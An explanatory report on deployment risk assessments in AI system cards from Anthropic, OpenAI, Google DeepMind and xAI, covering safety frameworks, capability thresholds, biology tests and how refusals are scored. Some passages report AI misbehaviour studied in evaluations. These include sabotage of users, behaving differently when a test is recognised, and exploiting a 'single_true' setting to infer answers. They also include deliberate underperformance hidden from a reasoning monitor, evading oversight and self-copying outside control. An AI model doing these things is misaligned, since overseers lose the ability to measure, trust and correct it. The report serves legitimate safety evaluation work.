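# Deployment risk assessments in AI system cards

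## What is a system card, and what does its risk assessment do?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the model's abilities, the dangers the developer tested for and the protections around the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish such documents with their major models, though Google DeepMind keeps the older name, "model card". The card includes a deployment risk assessment, in which the developer judges, before release, how much harm the model could do once people are using it and whether the protections make that harm unlikely enough.

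System cards for leading models are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to about 210 pages. Around 45 pages cover catastrophic risks and hacking. Most of the rest cover everyday harms to users, the models' conduct, their possible welfare and their scores on tests of ordinary skills.

Two other kinds of document support the system card. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It lists the abilities the company watches for and the steps it will take when a model has them. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the danger from all of a developer's models together.

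### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages, much as an electronic component comes with a datasheet. They presented the idea at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Their main concern was uneven performance across groups of people. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and errors of this kind were discovered only after the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine headings, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted test results reported separately for groups defined by traits such as age, sex and skin type, and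 for combinations of those groups. Their two sample cards described a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments.

Model cards have spread widely but unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them. Yet Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations still do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems.

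Misuse became a main focus in March 2023, when OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts had tested whether the model would give dangerous help, including with weapons and hacking, and OpenAI compared an early version with the one it launched. The word "system" was apt because the document also covered measures around the model, such as usage rules and monitoring. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in late 2023. The White House promise corresponds roughly to today's system card, and the Seoul promise to today's safety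 framework. Both promises were voluntary and allowed companies to withhold information that would be dangerous to release.

Mitchell and colleagues were mostly concerned with models that work badly for some of the people they affect. Risk assessments in 2026 mostly consider whether a model could give effective help to people who should not have it, or cause harm that nobody asked for.

### From framework to published card

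The work behind a system card starts with the developer's safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. For each kind of ability that could lead to such harm, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. It also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it treats a model as dangerous without extra protection. Anthropic's equivalent framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

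Thresholds written down beforehand tie a company's hands a little, since staff who want to ship a model cannot so easily decide afterwards that its results were fine. But each company owns its framework and can change it. Anthropic moved to a third version of its policy in February 2026. In August Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was redrafting its framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for hacking. (The breach, at a company that hosts AI models, had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing.)

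Anthropic describes its testing and review procedure in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners in April because of its hacking ability. Staff test several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. They use automated tests, trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous assistance out of the model. Specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. OpenAI produces internal Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, an internal committee makes recommendations, and leadership decides. The public normally gets only the card, which summarizes this internal work.

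Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a separate schedule from its system cards. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July. If a later model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic's policy requires it to publish how the new model changes the analysis, usually in the system card. A card can therefore update a risk report without repeating its full argument. In the Fable 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic rates the remaining risk from known biological and chemical weapons in one sentence and refers the reader to the August report for the reasons.

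Both companies also keep a second framework for legal purposes, mainly for California and the European Union. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May.

### The reasoning, with one example

Safety standards define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual steps for managing it: set the scope and criteria, identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and severe it would be, judge whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it until it is. System cards follow roughly this order, as one case from the Fable 5.1 card illustrates.

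In the threat model, a person with an undergraduate science degree tries to obtain and release an existing biological agent that could kill a great many people. Without help, this person would probably fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that the failure would happen in the laboratory, where success depends on hands-on knowledge and on working out why an experiment went wrong. A model becomes dangerous if it enables such a person to complete this laboratory work.

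This improvement in the person's chances is called uplift, and measuring it requires a baseline. Anthropic compared what people could do with Mythos Preview's help to what they could do with the tools of 2023. OpenAI's framework uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Because the baseline is fixed, a new model can count as dangerous even if it adds nothing to what last year's model already offered.

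Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Fable 5.1 has this ability, and chose to treat it as though it does. The assessment then considers safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. These include classifiers, which are separate automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and limits on who may have the filters lifted. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (tricks for getting help that the model should refuse) and guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, which Anthropic judged to be "low, but still not negligible". It released Fable 5.1 to the public with the filters on. Vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with some of the filters relaxed.

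Anthropic rates the risk in words, without a number. In April it had rated the same kind of risk from Mythos Preview "very low but not negligible", and a reader cannot tell from the two phrases how much the risks differ.

Test results matter more when a risk assessment relies on the model lacking an ability than when it relies on safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic assumes the model can help and relies on the safeguards, so a few points more or less on a virology test change little. For novel weapons, the threshold is whether a model can replace the scarce experts such work now requires, and the company concluded that this model can't. Anthropic added some extra filtering as a precaution, but its case relies largely on the tests, so the conclusion could be wrong if they understated the model's abilities.

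### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Tests can easily understate a model's ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because the prompt was poor, it lacked a tool or enough time, or it refused. Elicitation tries to remove those other causes so that the test shows the model's full ability. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied search and research tools, let the model reason at length, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. Anthropic then reported the highest score that any snapshot of the model reached on the automated biology tests. Even after such work, OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound, since further training, longer runs or better supporting software could reveal more ability.

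Refusals make dangerous abilities especially hard to test, because developers train their models to refuse the kind of question such tests contain. One remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used one for its red teaming and human trials of Mythos Preview. Because those trials take a long time, the version came from an earlier snapshot, and the company relied on automated scores to conclude that it was about as capable as the final model. But in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

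The other remedy is to adjust the score for refusals. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI treats reaching that threshold as a sign, but not proof, of dangerous ability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. The adjusted score is a deliberate overestimate, because the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

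All of this concerns capability, meaning what a model can do. Developers also test propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, and especially whether it acts against the intentions of its developer or user when nobody has asked for harm, which is called misalignment. Capability tests measure the model's best performance, while propensity tests measure its behaviour across a great many tasks, including rare lapses. Propensity tests normally use the version of the model that customers will get.

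A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on essentially every measure it had, but was still very concerned about the model's rare bad actions because it was so good at hacking.

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but no number of clean runs proves that it will always behave well. OpenAI expanded on this point six days after releasing Astra, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Evaluation awareness is one complication, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

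### What a card is not

The company that sells a model writes its system card, so the card is not an independent inspection. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself, and outside testers ran some. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They argue that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. Cards do contain some bad findings. Anthropic disclosed in April that it had discovered oversights late in its testing that put it at risk of underestimating its models, and OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These admissions are useful, but they don't answer the objection, because readers still cannot tell what was left out.

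Some omissions are justified. Astra, supervised by OpenAI's experts, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. OpenAI left out the product names, the detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because the affected systems might still be unpatched. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential, so they think fuller publication would not be enough and want auditors to have private access.

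The card also comes out too late for outsiders to influence the decision to launch, though they can still criticise it. Before Astra's launch, for example, OpenAI announced that it planned to make the model available soon and would give details of its tests in the system card at launch. Some of the risk arises even earlier, during internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for six weeks when the model's card appeared. Companies have safeguards for that stage too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers sealed-off environments during research and close monitoring during internal use.

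A system card can also change after publication. In the month after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected health test scores for Astra that a faulty set-up had distorted, rewrote parts of the alignment section, and added appendices on two more models and a new line of always-on agents. Checking the change log before using a figure from a card helps avoid relying on one that has since been corrected.

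A system card supplies test results and verdicts, but often leaves the reader to work out how firmly the results support the verdicts. It falls short of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be hard.

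## Which risks do developers assess, and how do their documents arrange them?

AI developers agree on most of the severe risks to assess, but they disagree about manipulation and about how to handle misbehaviour by the model itself. Their published documents range from eight pages to more than three hundred. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' safety frameworks as of late 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists capability thresholds first among the shared elements, but companies differ considerably in how many thresholds they set and what they do when a model reaches one.

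### The lists compared

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up or takes over the research that produces better models. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at the Critical threshold could open an unprecedented route. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, because of its hacking ability.

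Anthropic lists four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, automated research, and high-stakes sabotage. Sabotage becomes a concern when an organisation relies so heavily on a model, and gives it such wide access, that the model could do serious damage by working against its users.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for machine-learning research and misalignment. Misalignment was still an exploratory addition to the list in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which follows the previous version of the framework.

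xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sorts risks mainly by where the harm starts. Malicious use starts with a user's request, and loss of control starts with the model's own tendencies. A separate dual-use assessment measures abilities that could serve good or bad ends.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | A lower and a higher level, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons | Dual-use tests |
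| Hacking | High and Critical thresholds | Tested, but not on the policy's list | One level, with an earlier alert | Dual-use test |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical thresholds | On the list | Two levels, for acceleration and full automation | Not on the list |
| Misbehaviour by the model | Tested, but not a tracked category | High-stakes sabotage | A lower level for stealth and situational awareness | Loss of control |
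| Manipulation | Removed from the list in 2025 | Not on the list | One exploratory level | Dual-use test |

Similar labels can cover different risks and tests. For example, xAI's weapons heading includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but all its tests under that heading are about biology and chemistry. Its loss-of-control category is unusually broad, covering deception and sabotage, which could be catastrophic, as well as flattery of users and overconfidence, which xAI classes as non-catastrophic.

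A risk can also be important without being on a company's list. Anthropic's list has no entry for hacking, yet the company kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic tests for this ability at length and can act on the results, but its policy doesn't specify in advance a level that would oblige it to act.

### How a risk gets onto a list

OpenAI has the most explicit rules for deciding which risks to assess. A harm must meet the framework's definition of severe. There must be a plausible way for the model's ability to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that track the ability closely. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

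OpenAI places some risks that do not yet meet these criteria in research categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. These categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's deliberate underperformance on tests, and its ability to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control.

OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 after deciding that it did not fit the criteria, and now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google added this level before it had a settled way to measure the risk. It describes research on the risk as "nascent" and says the level may change substantially.

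xAI tests for manipulation with MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised, in which one model tries to trick another into uttering a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, against 13% for Grok 4. xAI reasons that a model which does badly at such a simple game poses little risk from advanced persuasion. That is some reassurance, but coaxing a codeword out of a chatbot is a long way from changing what people believe.

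OpenAI's requirement that risks be measurable is practical, since a company cannot assess a risk it has no way to test. But a serious danger can stay off the list merely because nobody has found a good test for it. The requirement that harm be sudden or irreversible also seems to exclude slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in public information.

Google DeepMind draws on internal lists of risks, in-house expertise and outside research to decide which harms could be significant or severe. Staff then identify the main foreseeable routes to each harm, and set the threshold at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow those routes.

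Both companies handle most other harms outside their frameworks. The Astra card includes tests on self-harm, violent threats, eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance on the model, with separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI reports how often the model responds safely on these subjects but sets no capability threshold for them. The harms can be severe, since a bad answer to a suicidal person can lead to their death. They fall outside the framework because they usually affect one person at a time, whereas the framework covers single abilities that could hurt thousands. A small failure rate across a very large number of users could still injure many people, and capability thresholds are poorly suited to detecting this.

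### Google's graded levels

The main threshold in Google's framework is the Critical Capability Level. A model at this level could create a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no protections. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to this level. These evaluations test the abilities that Google identifies as dangerous in its threat models.

Models can improve considerably between full assessments, so Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels. A model that crosses one might reach the critical level before the next assessment. Google then examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means new safeguards. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when the threshold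 was too low, but it means that a crossing commits Google to an analysis and not necessarily to new safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. If the card had given only a pass-or-fail verdict of "not reached", readers would not have known that the model was getting close to the critical level.

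In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant harm that falls short of severe. There are two so far, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. A model that reaches a tracked level already poses this smaller risk, whereas one that reaches an alert threshold may be close to posing a severe risk. Google gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", so outsiders cannot easily check how it separates the two.

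The level a model reaches determines how much justification Google requires. At a tracked level, staff assess the residual risk, and a governance body must find it acceptable before public release. At a critical level, staff must also provide a safety case. For the levels that concern research and misalignment, the same review applies before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

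Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows this scheme. Google assessed the model against both critical and tracked levels for weapons and for loss of control. It used only critical levels for hacking and manipulation because the framework has no tracked level for either. On automated research, it concluded that AI was not significantly accelerating AI development as a whole, although some parts of the process were becoming automated with people still involved.

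Google also uses the critical levels to recommend how well a developer should protect a model's weights. It uses a scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which higher levels mean protection against stronger attackers. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google recommends level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-equipped criminal groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team working on AI capabilities. Anyone who stole such a model could use it to build more powerful ones.

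Google DeepMind says these recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them, and it may accept weaker security if comparable models elsewhere are no better protected. It similarly reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if an equally capable public model already has few safeguards. This is often correct for a single release, but two companies could each cite the other's weak protections to excuse their own, and the total risk would still be high.

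### Anthropic's move away from pass or fail

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold of ability, the company would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Level 2 was the standard for less dangerous models, and level 3 added stronger protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined both in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, intending to fill them in as it learned more.

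Cards therefore stated their conclusions as a level. Anthropic first applied level 3 protections in May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4.5 under the same standard that November. Version 3 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this system with overall judgments of risk.

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests no longer settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

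Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act together. But governments moved slowly, US policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and uncertain test results were a weak argument for joint action.

The last reason was that the higher levels might demand protections no company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the requirements for its own levels 4 and 5 easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

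The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced the risk reports, which appear every three to six months. Outside experts must review them in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this. The company also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them.

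One objection to a sliding scale of words is that risk can more easily rise a little at a time without forcing a decision. Under the old system, crossing a threshold had a consequence that Anthropic had chosen in advance. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the model's alignment risk to be "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The old system would probably have hidden this increase, but readers can't tell from the card how many such increases would lead to a rating that required action.

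Another objection is that Anthropic turned some of its most demanding commitments into recommendations for the industry. The old policy would have required stronger protections for a sufficiently dangerous model whatever competitors did, but the new policy places the most ambitious protections among those recommendations. Anthropic replies that it is being open about what it can achieve alone, and that its risk reports will describe any gap between its own measures and the recommendations.

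The reasons support different parts of the change. Ambiguous test results are a good reason to use graded verdicts, because a yes or no would overstate the certainty of the evidence. They don't justify weaker obligations, since a company can commit to treating every doubtful case as dangerous, as Anthropic says it had been doing. The case for weaker obligations depends on the political climate and the difficulty of the highest protections, and it is only as strong as the claim that one company cannot meet them alone.

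Anthropic still uses thresholds under version 3. In the summaries on its website, it states that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy. Anthropic now adds an overall judgment to such findings.

### How the documents read

A document's order and length affect what a reader is likely to notice. Samadi (2026) argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that these documents have become part of how a model is made accountable to the public.

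The Mythos Preview card is about 245 pages long. It opens with a change log and an abstract, and the tests that Anthropic's policy requires follow near the front. This order is new. In the abstract of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic mentioned those tests last, after alignment and model welfare. By June, Anthropic was opening the executive summary of the Fable 5 card with them. Readers can now find the verdicts on catastrophic risk quickly.

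Numbered sections also make corrections easy to trace. The day after the Mythos Preview card came out, Anthropic removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had misattributed to the new model. It also revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, to match the group's latest report. The change log gives the section number for both changes.

The drawback is length, with the Fable 5 card reaching 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by a regular reviewer of these cards, skips the parts that had changed little since earlier models, but someone who has not read the earlier cards cannot do the same. Anthropic's web summaries help because they are short and cite numbered sections of the full card. The complete argument about overall risk is in a separate document, the risk report.

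OpenAI published the Astra card as a web page. A seven-point safety overview follows the change log, starting with the Critical verdict on hacking. The fifth point reports a decline in how well OpenAI can monitor Astra's reasoning, and its place on the first screen makes it hard to miss. The overview gives no verdict on biological weapons or AI self-improvement. Those verdicts come after sections on training data, internal use, everyday harms and jailbreaks.

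OpenAI's change log is more detailed than Anthropic's, but the changes can be hard to follow. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, it put Astra's new results in an appendix and added a note to the main text, so the card now contains two sets of figures. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded, because it had caused confusion. OpenAI warns that tests and grading methods change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones.

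Google publishes a short model card and a longer safety report. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to the cards for summaries and to the reports for full results. In April 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had criticised the Gemini 2.5 Pro card as meagre. Google replied that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. The expert worried that versions adapted for coding or hacking might then have no published results of their own, even though they can behave very differently from the original.

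Google's framework requires another full assessment of a new model version only if the model has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Readers of a later version's card may therefore have to look for that case in the cards of earlier versions. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) card describes a model based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which has its own card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index helps readers find earlier cards, but it shows only when Google last updated each card, not what changed.

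The Gemini 4 Argon report is much fuller, at more than 90 pages. For each kind of misuse, it covers the threat models, the assessment against the critical level, independent outside testing and a conclusion, so the domains are easy to compare. Surprisingly, the critical-level assessment is longest for manipulation, which Google calls an exploratory domain. It takes up about eleven pages there, compared with five for weapons and two for hacking.

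xAI published the Grok 4.20 card on the same day as the Mythos Preview card, and it is eight pages long. Four small tables hold all the results, so a reader can check the text against the numbers in a few minutes. One statement fails the check. xAI writes that Grok does worse than people on a test of genetic cloning problems, but the table gives the model 67% and people 60%.

The card lacks a standard for judging the scores. Grok 4.20 scored 54% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, against a human baseline of 22%, and xAI states no score at which it would have withheld the model. xAI responded to the biology and chemistry results by adding filters on users' requests. It argues that Grok does not substantially increase the risk from hacking because its capabilities do not exceed those of other leading models. Overall, xAI concludes that, with safeguards, the model does not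 pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. A reader would need a separate assessment of those earlier models to know how much risk that is.

The Grok 4.20 card also lacks some results. The model can run as a single agent or as several working together, but xAI ran its dual-use tests only on the single agent. xAI also gave outside testers an early version of the model, but the card doesn't name them or report their findings.

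## How do test results become a verdict on biological and chemical risk?

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High for biological and chemical risk, but not Critical. To decide this, it gave the model two sets of tests, one for each level, and compared the scores with indicative thresholds. Anthropic relies more on expert opinion and on trials in which people work with the model. Letting people try to build a weapon with the model's help would settle the question, but nobody can do that safely, so both companies run safer tests and infer the risk from the results.

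### What the two thresholds mean

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give meaningful help to novices who want to create a known severe threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. The tests for both thresholds concern biology. OpenAI uses the results as indicators for both biological and chemical risk because it thinks biological threats could be more severe. The tests could therefore miss the risk from a model that is unusually strong in chemistry.

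OpenAI chose its High-level tests to fit its hypothesis that laboratory work would be the main obstacle for novices. All four tests measure how well a model answers written questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. If novices would fail more often at another stage, such as obtaining materials, high scores would be weaker evidence of danger.

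### The High-level tests and their expert baselines

The virology test has 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, which helps explain why experts do so badly on the test. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about errors planted in common published procedures. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about procedures that scientists with doctorates used in their own work and that are not available online.

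| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI sets three of these thresholds at the 80th percentile of expert scores, so a model that passes has beaten roughly four-fifths of the experts who took the test. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31%. The other two groups were smaller, with 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends heavily on how two or three of them scored.

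To set the tacit-knowledge threshold, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and scored those answers as if one person had given them. A group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's, so this test's 80% threshold is probably stricter than the others.

The threshold may not need to be so high, because a novice could benefit from a model that is only as good as an average expert, or even somewhat worse. Anthropic uses the same virology test but sets its threshold at the expert average of 22.1%. Current models easily exceed both thresholds, but the choice would have mattered for earlier ones.

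After adjustment for refusals, Astra passed three of the four tests. It failed the one built from common published procedures but passed TroubleshootingBench, which is built from private procedures and ought to be harder. Different experts set the passing scores for the two tests, and OpenAI doesn't explain the result. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close to it, and is considering retiring both. That would leave the virology test as the only one of the four that Astra passes.

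### What to do with a refusal

Only the tacit-knowledge test, of the four, has a result that depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra's raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, and its adjusted score to 54. The difference is 16, so Astra refused or only partly answered 16 questions, which OpenAI counted as failures in the raw score and as successes in the adjusted score. Astra answered the remaining six incorrectly. The 80% threshold requires 48 correct answers, so Astra would have reached it by correctly answering ten of those 16 questions.

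Astra would probably have got the ten more correct answers it needed to pass if it had answered the questions it refused, unless those were much harder for it than the rest. It answered 38 of the other 44 questions correctly, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the refused questions right. Guessing among the four options would have given it about four.

SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions and scores the rest. On the tacit-knowledge test, this method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. On the virology test, it would raise OpenAI's raw score of 56% to about 60%, compared with 63% when refusals count as correct.

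Each way of scoring refusals biases the result. Counting them as failures makes a cautious model look incapable, while counting them as successes makes it look more capable the more it refuses, even if its abilities haven't changed. OpenAI had the second problem with Astra, which refused more often than earlier models on some of the High-level tests. Some scores jumped as a result, and OpenAI attributes most of the jump to safety training. Leaving refusals out works well when there are few of them, but in another assessment SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of some question sets. The questions they answered may be unrepresentative, perhaps easier than the rest.

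OpenAI's method is the most cautious of the three for a safety decision, because it can't miss an ability masked by a refusal. But it is a poor way to track progress from one model to the next. A helpful-only model avoids most of the problem, and OpenAI uses one for the Critical-level tests.

### Tests for the Critical threshold

Designing a new biological threat would require, among other things, predicting what a change to an organism or molecule will do before anyone makes it. OpenAI measures this skill with four tests that use harmless stand-ins. The subjects of three tests are a virus used in gene therapy, an ordinary human protein, and a virus that infects bacteria. The fourth uses existing academic results from particles that cannot reproduce. Three of the four tests are new and use unpublished data, so the model cannot have memorised their answers.

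Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds. The scores were 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 for the gene-therapy virus, 0.40 against 0.60 for the human protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 for the academics' particles. On the bacterial virus, where lower is better, the score was 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40. Where OpenAI also reports a result for Astra's helpful-only version, the score given here is the better of the two. On the gene-therapy test, where Astra came closest, it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

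These thresholds have a weaker basis than the High-level ones because OpenAI has no expert scores to compare with. OpenAI writes that setting a threshold for each new test is difficult. It chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the bacterial virus, it also used a statistical forecast based on which mutations had occurred before. The experts had to estimate how well a model must do on a harmless task before it becomes worrying on a dangerous one, and there is little experience to check such estimates against.

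A low score is still reasonable evidence that a model can't design something new, because predicting the effects of single changes to a well-studied protein is an easier and much more limited task. A high score would show much less, since design is only one of the obstacles. OpenAI names another, coming up with the idea in the first place, which none of the four tests measures. The tests also don't measure whether a model could complete the engineering cycle alone, which is the other route to Critical.

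The Astra card reports two older tests for the last time, both with flaws that could make their scores misleading. In one, the model had to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model how many were correct, but some interim versions inferred it from a test environment setting whose name included "single_true". With that information, guessing would score about 20% on average, and the threshold was only 30%. Astra scored zero. In the other test, OpenAI graded the model's DNA designs with a second AI model instead of laboratory measurements, so a higher score could reflect the grader's mistakes rather than better designs.

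A model may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had held back. This is evidence that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance if asked, but not that it did so on the biology tests.

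The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also rates both GPT-6.2 models as High. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, results were slightly worse on the High-level tests and slightly better on the Critical-level tests. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because they may have deliberately underperformed.

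OpenAI has begun to test some of the abilities that the Astra card left out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation in which the model had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance. OpenAI does not yet have an indicative threshold for this test. In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science gave a version without biological safeguards short, open-ended prompts, as an unskilled attacker might. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Two experts are a small panel, but the exercise directly tested the model's ability to come up with ideas.

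### SecureBio's results

SecureBio tested Astra independently before release, using versions OpenAI supplied with production filters switched off. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On two other tests of biological knowledge, Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or worse. The gains were clearer on longer tasks. When SecureBio asked models to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor.

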